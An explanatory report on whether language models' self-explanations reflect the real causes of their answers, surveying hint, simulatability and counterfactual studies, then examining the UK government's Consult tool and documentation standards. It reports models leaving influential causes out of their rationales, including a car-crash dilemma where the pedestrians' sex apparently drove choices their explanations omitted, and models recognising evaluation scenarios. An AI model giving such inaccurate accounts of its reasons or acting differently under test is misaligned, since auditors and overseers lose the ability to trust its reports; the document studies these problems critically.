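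Some of this is unsurprising, because Gurnee and colleagues built their tool by selecting patterns for their effect on the model's words, and such patterns would be expected to affect what the model reports. The contrast with the remaining 93% is more informative. The tool also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, which would exclude most policy ideas, and the authors describe it as approximate and incomplete. Above all, these experiments mostly tested whether the model could name a concept, rather than whether it could identify that concept as the cause of an answer.

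### Why passing the test does not certify an explanation

A failed test is fairly strong evidence that the rationales are incomplete. If adding the minister's preference changes 31 recommendations beyond chance and 23 of the rationales don't mention it, those 23 leave out something that affected the recommendations. The officials can conclude this without knowing anything else about the model. Every explanation leaves things out, but this omission matters for the officials' purpose because they chose a factor that a reader would want to know about.

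Even if all 34 rationales had cited the minister's preference, there would be several reasons not to conclude that the model's explanations are faithful.

The first is that the model might cite the minister whether or not the preference had any effect. In the invented results, 14 of the 60 unchanged briefings (23%) cite the minister, almost the same rate as in the changed ones. A reader who sees the preference in a rationale therefore learns nothing about whether it changed the recommendation. A model that ended every rationale with "having considered the minister's views" would score 100% on the standard measure, but its rationales would be equally uninformative. Testers should report both rates, and the gap between them is probably more useful than either.

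A rationale can also name a real cause but misstate its importance. "The minister's preference was one of several considerations" could describe a preference that slightly influenced the recommendation or one that was the whole reason for it. Telling these cases apart would require repeated runs with the other considerations removed.

Good results for one factor may not carry over to another, or even to a different version of the same factor. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. In its reasoning, the model mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A tester who had tried only harmful hints would have given it an excellent score. Similarly, the officials' test of the minister's preference doesn't show whether the model favours the first document in the file, or the longest.

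Researchers could test other factors too, but the number of tests grows quickly. Twenty factors that are each either present or absent can combine in more than a million ways, and some may matter only in combination. A minister's preference, for example, might have no effect on the model's answer when the evidence is strong but determine it when two evaluations conflict. Some factors will also go untested because nobody has thought of them.

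Finally, a model may behave differently in a test. In one condition, Gema and colleagues found signs in up to 14% of one model's reasoning traces that it had identified the scenario as an evaluation. Leaving those traces out barely changed their results, though this would miss any case where the model recognised the evaluation but didn't mention it in its reasoning. A model might also mention a hint about unauthorised access to an answer key simply because the hint is conspicuous. A remark in the ninth email of a thread is much less conspicuous, so officials would get a more realistic result by planting the minister's preference there.

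## Whether a model's explanations help people predict it

A rationale that leaves out the minister's preference may still be worth reading. Suppose it cites weak evaluation results, and the model does recommend closing programmes with weak evaluations more often than other programmes. A reader can then anticipate what the model will recommend for the next programme. Researchers use the term simulatability for the extent to which an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

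In the hint experiments, researchers planted one cause and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. A simulatability test measures how much an explanation conveys about the model's behaviour in general, so an incomplete explanation can get partial credit. The best evidence for self-explanations comes from such tests.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used seven datasets, six of which describe people such as patients, employees and bank customers. The seventh consists of dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Every question had two possible answers. For heart disease, the test went like this:

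1. The model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether he has heart disease and explains its prediction.
2. The researchers pick another patient from the dataset who differs in one or two details, such as age.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees both descriptions and the first model's answer about the first patient. It predicts the first model's answer about the second.
4. The predictor tries again, this time with the explanation.
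5. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer about the second patient.

They did this for 7,000 pairs of questions and averaged the results over five predictors. The simulatability gain is the predictors' accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. But a predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain only 10 points, while one that is right 60% of the time can gain 40. The researchers therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

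normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The explanations thus removed about a third of the predictors' errors, a normalised gain of 34.7% (9.55 points out of a possible 27.50). A normalised gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative one would mean that the explanations made predictions worse.

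All 18 models had positive scores, with plain gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. Size mattered mainly among the smaller models. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, the normalised gain rose with each increase in size, from 11.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 35.6% at 32 billion. But a Gemma 3 model with only 4 billion parameters scored highest, and Claude Opus 4.5 (28.4%) scored below the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 (33.8%).

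### Where the gain comes from

Much of this gain may have little to do with a model's knowledge of itself. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. Predictors did slightly better with the model's own explanations in all five families. With the substitutes, the normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3, so the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Two models that give the same answer about a patient have probably learned similar facts about heart disease, and any competent account of those facts will help a predictor.

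The paper treats the remaining tenth as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. But the test was fairly easy to pass, because each substitute explanation came from a model explaining its own answer, without having seen how the first model answered other questions. An outsider who had studied a few hundred of the first model's answers might explain that model's answers just as well. The experiment therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that self-explanations contain information nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs.

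The benefit of explanations also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points from explanations, while the three weaker ones gained 11 or 12. Without explanations, the predictors too often predicted that a small change in the question would change the answer. When the answer had stayed the same, one of them, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without explanations and 18.2% of the time with them.

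All these predictors were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tested people, and found that explanations made their predictions more accurate and increased their confidence. The explanations counteracted a tendency to assume that the model would repeat its original answer, the opposite of the mistake gpt-oss-20b made. How much they helped also depended on how the researchers had altered the questions. However, people may gain just as much confidence from an explanation that misleads them.

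### Why a predictive explanation can omit a cause

An explanation can be a good guide to a model's behaviour even if it leaves out some of the causes or names something that had no effect.

Suppose the department's drafting model ignores evaluations and recommends whatever the minister prefers in nine briefings out of ten. Over the past year, the minister has wanted to close exactly the programmes with weak evaluations, and the model's rationales cite those evaluations. A reader who believes the rationales will predict 90% of the recommendations correctly. If readers were right half the time without the rationales, the normalised gain is 80%, more than twice the best score in the 18-model study. If a new minister wants to close the most expensive programmes instead, the reader's predictions will start to fail.

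A simulatability test can reveal an omitted cause only if that cause varies independently among the related questions. The department could fix its test by including programmes where the evaluation conflicts with the minister's preference. But it would first have to think of that preference as a possible cause, just as testers have to think of possible causes when they choose which hints to plant.

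In one of the dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to decide for a car that would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. It chose to drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Only the sex of the pedestrians had changed, so unless one of the answers was a fluke, sex affected the choice and was missing from the explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

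In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading", although some of the predictors might have been wrong anyway.

Results also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. The normalised gain was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for the dilemmas about car crashes, where explanations from the Gemma 3 models made predictions worse. Policy advice is closer to the dilemmas in that it often weighs some people's interests against others'. One set of questions about car crashes is weak evidence about policy briefings, but it is a reason not to assume that the results for medical questions apply to them.

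On questions about a person's income, explanations were more often highly misleading when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. This is some evidence against the suspicion that models mostly hide prejudice. On these questions, they probably struggle to put a complicated judgement into words.

### Which kinds of explanation help most

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) had three small open-weight models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then had to predict how each model would answer a second question about the same passage. Hong and Roth varied the explanation GPT-5-mini received for the model's first answer.

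| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in points |
| --- | --- |
| The model's chain of thought, written before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| A fixed phrase quoting the sentence that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's own rationale, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential evidence that another model had rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |

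The researchers found the most influential sentence by altering parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the answer. Quoting that sentence helped the predictor far more than the model's own rationale did, and a more fluent version of such evidence hardly helped. Someone relying on a briefing may likewise learn more from the sentence a model drew on than from a polished paragraph about it.

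The chains of thought did best, but mostly because they contained useful information about the passage. Llama-3's chain of thought raised accuracy by 24.0 points for predicting Llama-3 itself and by an average of 18.2 points for predicting the other two models, so about three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama-3.

Mayne and colleagues found the reverse ranking for the Qwen 3 models, whose short explanations to users were more helpful than their chains of thought. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Working through a passage brings out facts that the next question may need, whereas a patient's description is already a short list of facts. The chains of thought were also five times as long as the explanations. A department can't assume that either kind of text is always better to keep.

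### Explanations that say what would have changed the answer

A model can also explain itself with a counterfactual, such as "I would have recommended keeping the programme if the evaluation had found a 5% effect." Anyone with access to the model can test this by changing the figure and running the model again.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this kind of test on ten models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. In one task, a model judged whether a film review was positive or negative. It then edited the review as lightly as it could to change its own judgement, and judged the edited version. The researchers counted the edit as faithful if the judgement changed. In the other task, the model judged whether one sentence followed from another. Larger models succeeded more often, with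 the success rate rising by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

The researchers also tried asking models to identify the main reasons for their judgement before editing. The edits became smaller, and more of them fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence, which made the explanations more plausible. But the edits changed the model's judgement less often, so the explanations were less faithful.

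Success on this test may show competence more than self-knowledge. A model that can write a hostile film review can replace "wonderful" with "dreadful", and almost any capable model would then change its judgement. A successful edit also identifies only one change that is enough to alter the answer. The model might also have kept the programme if the minister had favoured it. A failed edit is more informative because a single run can show that the explanation is false, as when the adviser raises the effect to 5% and the model still recommends closure.

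### What training achieves

Developers might be able to train models to explain themselves better. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They inserted a word or a biased hint into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. In one of their examples, the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. A model might answer "to be helpful", but switch to "to take credit" if the question says that Jordan *secretly* stayed late. A faithful explanation of the second answer would mention the secrecy.

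Each model's score was the correlation between whether an insertion changed its answer and whether its explanation mentioned the insertion. A model that mentions every insertion, or none, scores zero, so a model gets no credit for citing the minister in every rationale.

The researchers compared two kinds of training. In supervised training, models learned from examples to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For inserted words, the correlation between their replies and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But these models still struggled to mention the influential words in their explanations and often wrote that a word had not affected the decision.

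Reinforcement learning worked better. The researchers rewarded a model when its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or omitted one that had not. For inserted words, Llama's explanations then scored 0.54 and Qwen's 0.40. The paper reports higher scores for biased hints, but those two scores are the same for both kinds of training, which may be a mistake.

Before training began, the researchers recorded which insertions changed the models' answers, and they did not update this record afterward. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changes in the models' answers rather than their explanations. The skill also transferred poorly from one kind of influence to another. Llama scored only 0.18 on biased hints after training on inserted words. Training on hints did not help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no similar transfer in either direction.

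Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained larger models directly for simulatability by rewarding chains of thought that let another model predict the answer to an altered question. When the alteration removed a planted cue, such as a professor's opinion, the score rose by 35 points. This score combines how often the predictor spotted a cue's influence with how often it avoided false alarms. On more varied related questions, accuracy rose by only 2 points, though the researchers had deliberately made these questions hard by keeping only ones where the predictor's own answer differed from the model's. The training also failed to carry over from cues that favoured an answer to cues that argued against one.

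These results suggest that developers can train a model to report the kinds of influence they already have in mind, but that training it to report others will be much harder. An earlier study, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025), was more encouraging about transfer. It removed each word of a text in turn to find the one that most supported the model's answer, then trained two older models to name that word when asked for the most important one. On short social-media posts, removing the word that the larger model named changed its answer in 14.0% of cases before training and 25.5% afterwards.

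Training in one style of explanation also improved others, though a few combinations of task and style got worse. For example, a model that had learned to name the decisive word became better at rewriting a text so that its own answer would change. The scores remained low partly because one word seldom decides an answer. For the larger model, even the explanations that Doi and colleagues constructed for training passed the test only about 30% of the time.

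### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Because faithfulness is so hard to measure and to train, Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also judge explanations by their actionability, or whether they help people make better-informed decisions. They propose three uses for self-explanations. A model could translate technical explanations into plain language for non-experts. It could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to a doctor. Several models could also argue for different positions so that a group considers more of them before deciding. Researchers would test whether explanations help by giving them to some people and not others, then comparing the accuracy and speed of their decisions.

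This suits the adviser, who can read any evaluation that a rationale cites. An auditor reads the same rationale to find out whether the model leans towards the minister's view. A hundred well-argued rationales that cite only evaluations would suggest that it doesn't, and better arguments would give him even less reason to suspect that it does.

Herrewijnen and colleagues partly accept this objection. They call actionability a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute, and cite studies in which people found explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. Yet they suggest that when models make decisions themselves, self-explanations could help auditors and people who want to contest a decision. An unfaithful explanation does the most damage in these cases. A fair test of actionability would therefore have to include auditors and measure whether the explanations helped them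 find a bias the researchers had planted.

### Whether AI is held to a double standard

People also misreport their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

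Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by drawing on common ideas about likely reasons rather than by observing their own minds. Part of their evidence came from other experiments, in which outsiders who knew only the situation suggested much the same reasons as the people in it. The experiment that swapped explanations between models made a similar comparison, and explanations from other models did almost as well as the model's own.

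Critics can object that demanding faithful explanations from a model holds AI to a double standard, because governments accept civil servants' reasons without demanding the same of them. This is a good objection to anyone who wants a complete causal explanation of every sentence a model drafts, since no human author could provide one either.

The objection is weaker against the more modest view that a model's account of its reasons is poor evidence of what produced its answer. Where bias matters, institutions don't rely on people's own accounts either. They require officials to declare their financial interests, and universities have examiners mark anonymous scripts, because a sincere denial of bias proves little. Treating a model's rationale with the same caution holds models and people to the same standard.

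Another reply is that people can question human authors and hold them responsible. If an official says she closed a programme because its evaluation was weak, a colleague can ask why another programme with an equally weak evaluation is still open. She then has to point to a relevant difference, change one of the decisions or lose credibility. Her employer can also discipline her if she misled anyone, which gives her a reason to check her explanation before she offers it. GPT-5.2, by contrast, stated a principle against taking active measures, departed from it when the men and women changed places, and faced no consequences.

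Being answerable doesn't make the official's account accurate. The shoppers in the experiment were sincere, and more questions would probably have produced more sincere denials. Questioning helps mostly because it leads to other evidence, such as emails, colleagues' recollections and contradictions between her decisions. The official is still answerable when a model drafts her briefing.

A model that many departments use can repeat an unnoticed habit in all of them, whereas one official's habit affects the files she handles. This is a difference of degree, since people who train and work together also share prejudices.

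Finally, a stricter standard for models may be fair because models are easier to test. Anyone with access to a model can rerun it, whereas Nisbett and Wilson could detect the effect of position only by comparing many shoppers, since nobody can make the same choice twice without remembering the first.

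## Documentation standards applied to the UK's consultation-analysis tool

The UK government runs 500 to 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. To help sort the responses, the Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Consult, a tool based on a large language model. DSIT has published an entry for Consult in a government register, several evaluations and the tool's code, which is far more than DOGE or Deloitte volunteered about their use of AI. But people who rely on a finding, or whose responses contributed to it, may still not get the explanation they need.

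Without AI, officials usually read a sample of responses, agree on a list of themes, then read everything and record which themes each response raises. Consult follows the same order. In the register entry, DSIT's *Consult*, the team describes these steps:

1. The model expands the consultation question with background from the government's proposals.
2. It labels each written response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
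3. It extracts themes from batches of responses that share a label.
4. It merges similar themes into a shorter list and rewords them neutrally.
5. It compares each response with the list, assigns any themes that fit and gives a reason for its choice.

Officials intervene twice. Before step 5, they edit the list and can merge, split, add or remove themes. Afterwards, they can open a response, see the themes Consult has ticked and change them.

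DSIT's example is a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, with themes such as "freedom of choice" and "descriptive food labelling". Suppose a respondent writes, "Put the sugar content on the front and let people decide", and Consult files this only under "freedom of choice". She might reasonably want to know why Consult didn't also file it under labelling.

### The Scottish evaluation

The team first evaluated Consult on a live consultation about the Scottish Government's proposal to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as Botox injections. According to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations responded. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, report that four officials worked on the list of themes, and six then went through the responses and corrected the themes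 Consult had assigned.

The reviewers made no changes to 60% of responses. To give partial credit for the rest, the evaluators used a measure called the F1 score. For a single response, it works out as

F1 = 2 × themes on both lists / (themes on Consult's list + themes on the reviewer's list)

If a reviewer added "descriptive food labelling" to the response about sugar, the score would be 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67. A perfect match scores 1, and two lists with nothing in common score 0. Consult averaged 0.76. There is no agreed threshold for a good score, so the evaluators compared this average with the 0.81 that two people scored against each other in an earlier consultation.

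Disagreements about single responses might not matter if the most common themes stay the same, but on the question Makinson and colleagues chose as an illustration, the corrections changed which theme came first. Consult found theme A most often, in 318 responses, and theme B in 277. After the corrections, B led with 329 and A had fallen to 250. On four of the six questions, one theme moved by four or five places. Makinson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the corrections had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked. The evaluators replaced the themes' names with letters, so readers can't judge whether the change in the top theme would have mattered for policy.

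Consult also rarely identified reasons that were missing from the list of themes. It could label a response "Other" if the reason was not on the list, or "No Reason Given" if there was none. It used "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's "No Reason Given" label because they thought the person had given a reason.

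Consult did not cause all of these problems. Reviewers sometimes chose "Other" by mistake, or to mark a response as negative. They later concluded that Consult's original long list, which they had helped shorten, had covered most of the missing themes. A provenance record that described only the model would omit the reviewers' edits.

### Reviewers who have already seen the answer

The Scottish reviewers saw Consult's themes before they made their own judgement, and took a median of 23 seconds over each response. A reviewer who is unsure or in a hurry will probably leave the themes it selected unchanged. High agreement may therefore mean that Consult was right, or that reviewers deferred to it.

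The same problem affects a much larger evaluation, for a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consultation on disability benefits. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers. Two reviewers independently checked each of the first 17,000 answers, and one checked each of the rest. The team reports that Consult agreed with a reviewer more closely than two reviewers agreed with each other.

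This could easily happen even if Consult were mediocre. Suppose two reviewers start from Consult's themes for the same 100 responses. Each independently picks 20 to change, and they never make the same change. Each then agrees with Consult on 80 responses, but they agree with each other only on the roughly 64 (80% of 80) that neither changed. Consult looks more consistent than the reviewers because both started from its themes.

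The comparison also used different answers for the two scores, and officials gave more feedback on the themes between the two phases. For responses to surveys by a campaigning website, which the team evaluated separately, Consult's score nearly doubled from one phase to the next:

| Responses | F1, Consult and a reviewer | F1, two reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scottish consultation | 0.76 | Not measured |
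| Independent Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| DWP consultation | 0.816 (second phase) | 0.710 (first phase) |
| DWP campaign surveys, first phase | About 0.46 and 0.42 | About 0.48 |
| DWP campaign surveys, second phase | About 0.86 | Not measured |

The team calls this a marked improvement but doesn't explain it. Some of it may be due to better themes, and some to reviewers making fewer corrections.

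In the register entry, DSIT describes an earlier test, from November 2024, in which people apparently labelled the responses from scratch. A senior adviser supplied the reference answers. Two other advisers matched her themes 70–73% of the time, and the model matched her themes 62% of the time. The test covered only 600 responses and used an earlier version of the tool, so it is weak evidence about Consult today. But it is the only one of these tests in which people didn't start from the model's answers and the only one in which they clearly did better than the model.

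Publicity for the tool has made the comparison look even better. The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, used Consult on more than 50,000 responses. The government announced in a press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, that Consult had agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other. The Incubator for AI reports fairer figures in *Insights*, a list of its evaluations and blog posts, where it says reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64–69% of responses.

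The Department for Transport built a separate consultation-analysis tool with the Alan Turing Institute. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation*, published in December 2025, tested the tool in live use and "blind", against themes that people had assigned without seeing the tool's answers. It also looked for differences between groups of respondents. According to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*, the tool was systematically less accurate for some demographic groups. For Consult, the Incubator found no such difference between disabled and non-disabled respondents to the DWP consultation. But if reviewers tended to accept Consult's answers, this would also have hidden some of its bias.

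As of July 2026, the most recent evaluation of Consult listed by the Incubator for AI was from September 2025 and covered 800 responses about digital inclusion. Officials identified the main themes faster, but still had to read every response to write the full report. The team plans a wider rollout in 2027, according to its *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. A blind test before then would be more useful than another count of the ticks reviewers left unchanged.

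By then, officials may be checking a much smaller share of responses. The Scottish reviewers did not want to keep checking every response, but they were wary of relying on unchecked results. For the Water Commission, the government said that experts needed only 22 hours to check the results. If that means 22 hours of one person's time, it allows less than two seconds for each of the 50,000 responses, so the experts must have checked a sample. The Incubator reports strong support for Consult among 144 members of the public who discussed it, partly because people oversee it. That support might be weaker if officials read only one response in twenty.

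### From themes to a published finding

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published its results in October 2025 in its *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation*. It had received 47,983 responses, about 33,000 of which answered questions that campaigners had set. For each of its own 17 questions, DWP listed the ten most common themes, with counts and percentages. In an annex, it named Consult, described what the tool did and explained how officials edited the themes. It also published the evaluation. Of the cases so far, this is probably the best provenance record that an author published without pressure from a journalist or a court.

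The department's documentation still leaves some basic things unclear. In the main text, the department wrote that each response was "individually reviewed" to identify its themes, which readers could easily take to mean that a person had read every response. The annex explains that Consult identified the themes, but it doesn't explain whether the published counts include the reviewers' corrections.

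The figures for question 2, which asked how to support people who would lose their Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, also contain an error. The department reported that over half of responses (5,917, or 51.6%) called for keeping the existing criteria. But it also reported 12,526 responses to the question, and 5,917 is only 47% of that. The percentages in the table fit a total of about 11,460. The mistake may have nothing to do with AI, and readers can notice it only because the department published the counts. But they can't tell which total is right, so they don't know whether "over half" is true.

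The department also combined responses that raised less common themes with responses that did not really answer the question, labelling both "Other". That label applied to 64% of responses to the last question. Someone who had made an unusual argument could not tell from the table whether anyone had recognised it as an argument.

### What a respondent can learn from the register

The register entry for Consult follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form that UK public bodies fill in to describe their algorithmic tools. Central government departments must use it as a matter of government policy, although no statute requires it. Tennison (2026), in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, describes it as setting out what departments must share about algorithms "in deployment". DSIT entered the following for Consult:

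| Part of the standard | DSIT's answers, shortened | Explanation it serves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner and responsibility | DSIT's Incubator for AI, under its director. No external supplier. | Accountability |
| Description and rationale | The steps, the expected savings, the manual process Consult replaces and an alternative the team rejected | Provenance of a general kind |
| Decision-making process | Civil servants review the results. The tool makes no decisions, so there is no appeals process. | Provenance and accountability |
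| Tool and model specification | The prompts run in sequence on GPT-4o. Results of the 2024 test. | Provenance, with some evidence of reliability |
| Data specification | Past consultations and invented responses, used for testing | Provenance of a general kind |
| Risks and impact assessments | Possible bias, opaque reasoning, specialist language and unsettled legal questions | None directly |

The woman who wrote about sugar could learn from this that a language model might have sorted her response, roughly how, and which team is responsible for the tool, but not whether the department running the consultation had used Consult, which themes the tool assigned to her response, or whether an official had changed them. DSIT refers anyone with a complaint about a response to the department running the consultation.

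The entry also does not show why Consult left out labelling. According to DSIT, the model generates a reason for each assignment, but the entry does not record whether anyone reads or keeps these reasons. Scottish officials sometimes wanted to know why Consult had put a response under a theme. If the woman obtained the model's reason, it might be that she "emphasises personal decision-making", but that would be a self-explanation, and nobody appears to have tested whether these are faithful. DSIT acknowledges that the model's decision-making is opaque, and its main safeguard is that officials combine the output with their own expertise.

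She can show that the label is incomplete without knowing the cause, because her response plainly mentions labelling. The cause would matter more if the error were part of a pattern, for example, if Consult tended to miss the second point in a short response, or points made in poor English. To check for such a pattern, someone would have to rerun many responses with altered wording, as in the experiments with hints.

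Some of the answers in the entry are also unhelpful or out of date. DSIT entered "No" for external suppliers, although the model belongs to OpenAI and runs on a Microsoft service. For the model version, it gave the programming interface's version date, February 2024, which is before OpenAI released GPT-4o. In a copy from May 2026, the entry still described Consult as "Pre-deployment" with a limited number of test users, although DWP had by then published a major policy document that relied on it. DSIT filed the entry before the standard required it, but nobody seems to have updated it as the tool came into use.

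### The general standards

Several other standards deal with explaining AI systems. None was written for consultations, but all could apply to Consult or the model inside it.

| Standard | What it asks for | Does it bind? | Explanation it mainly serves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NISTIR 8312 (2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology | A reason or evidence for each output, in a form its users understand, that reflects how the system works. The system should also operate only within its limits. | No | Causal explanation |
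| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), from two international standards bodies | Guidance on choosing methods of explanation for different audiences and stages of a system's life | No, unless a contract or regulator adopts it | Causal explanation |
| IEEE 7001 (2021), from an engineers' association | Levels of transparency from 0 to 5, set separately for users, the public, certifiers, investigators and lawyers | No, unless a contract or regulator adopts it | Causal explanation, and provenance through logs |
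| Model cards and system cards | The developer's account of a model or product, its intended uses, its test results and its limits | Mostly not, though some laws now require similar documents | Provenance of the tool, and evidence of reliability |
| Australia's AI transparency statements | An agency's account of why and how it uses AI, and how it monitors it | Yes, under government policy, for most Australian federal agencies | Accountability, and a very general provenance record |

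NIST's four principles are the most demanding for Consult. The first requires a reason or evidence with each output, and the model's stated reasons would satisfy it if officials could see them. The second requires an explanation that its audience can understand, which a sentence of plain English usually is. The third, explanation accuracy, is close to faithfulness. As a simple first test of it, DSIT could delete the words a reason relies on and check whether the theme disappears.

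NIST's fourth principle is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. The Scottish figures suggest that Consult did badly on this, because it so rarely used "Other". In the DWP evaluation, only the reviewers had a "None of the above" option. Consult could leave a response without a theme, but it could not record whether the person had made a new point or no point. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of responses, which is fairly low, but they started from Consult's answers here too.

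ISO/IEC TS 6254 is less useful as a test, because it mostly helps teams choose between explanation methods. Applying it to Consult would lead DSIT to treat the respondent, the minister and the official who edits the themes as separate audiences. At present, the respondent and the minister have to rely on the same register entry, and the official gets a screen of tick boxes.

IEEE 7001 allows more precise requirements. Level 3 requires a way for users to request an explanation of what the system has just done, and level 4 requires a way for them to ask what it would do in a given situation. An official could use a level 4 feature to ask whether Consult would still choose "freedom of choice" if the woman had not written "let people decide". The answer would be good evidence only if the software processed the edited response instead of asking the model to guess the result.

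In 2019, researchers, mostly at Google, proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model and give test results broken down by group. System cards cover a whole product and have become long reports, mostly about safety. DSIT filled the register's field for model architecture with a link to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o. In that card, OpenAI discloses little about the architecture, devotes much of the space to the risks of the model's voice, and includes nothing about sorting responses into themes. The Incubator's evaluations are much closer to a model card for this task.

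Australia's statements are the least detailed, because each covers a whole agency. An agency can comply by describing the kinds of work it uses AI for and how it monitors them, without listing every tool. A British version would let readers learn that DWP analyses text with AI, but not that it did so for a particular consultation.

### Why most standards describe a system and not a document

A tool's owner writes most of these documents, usually before anyone has used the tool on a particular set of responses. In May 2025, DSIT could describe GPT-4o and the order of the prompts, but not which themes DWP officials would add to Consult's list that summer or how many assignments reviewers would change. The officials who knew those details worked in a different department and were writing a separate document.

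Describing the system once also avoids having to explain GPT-4o again for each of several hundred consultations a year. The standards developed largely in response to products that could harm people and automated decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan, so it makes sense that they document the product or the decision. European law gives people some rights to an explanation of such decisions. A consultation report is neither a product nor a decision about an individual, so Consult "makes no decisions" and has no appeals process, even though its counts may influence a decision about millions of people.

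NIST's principles and the higher IEEE levels apply to individual outputs, but explaining each output isn't enough to check a total. The finding that 5,917 responses supported keeping the criteria for a benefit combines 5,917 assignments. Even if Consult gave a faithful reason for each one, a reader would not know how many responses it had missed, or that the percentage didn't match the total.

A record for one document could be fairly short. It would include the final list of themes with their full descriptions, the changes officials made to that list, the exact model version, the number of responses a person checked, and whether the published counts included corrections. DWP's annex already covers part of this, and the rest should be available from Consult's files.

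### Tracing findings to responses and publishing error rates

A department could let readers check the tool's results instead of describing the tool in more detail. Each theme in a report would link to the responses assigned to it, and the department would publish Consult's error rate for that theme beside the count.

Error rates for each theme are much more useful than one average score. On the Scottish question where the top two themes changed places, reviewers removed theme A from 84 (26%) of the 318 responses Consult had assigned it to. They added it to 16 others, so Consult had missed 6% of the 250 responses that belonged there. For theme B, 6% of Consult's assignments were wrong, but it had missed 21% of the responses that belonged there. A score of 0.76 does not show that Consult assigned A too often and B too rarely.

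Departments could also use these rates to correct the counts:

corrected count = Consult's count × (1 − share wrong) / (1 − share missed)

For theme A this gives 318 × 0.74 / 0.94, or about 250, which matches the reviewers' count because they had checked every response. In a larger consultation, officials could estimate the rates from a random sample and apply them to the rest. The sample would have to include responses that Consult had not assigned to the theme, because any it missed would be among them. Reviewers should also label the sample without seeing Consult's answers. At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds per response, 1,000 responses would take between six and seven hours, and blind labelling would take longer. Estimates for rare themes would be rough.

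Links to the responses would serve as justification. A journalist who doubted that 5,917 people had asked to keep the criteria could check a hundred of their responses. The links exist, because DWP officials can already search the responses by theme on Consult's dashboard. The Scottish Government also publishes individual responses with respondents' consent, as its consultation page *Regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* (2024) shows.

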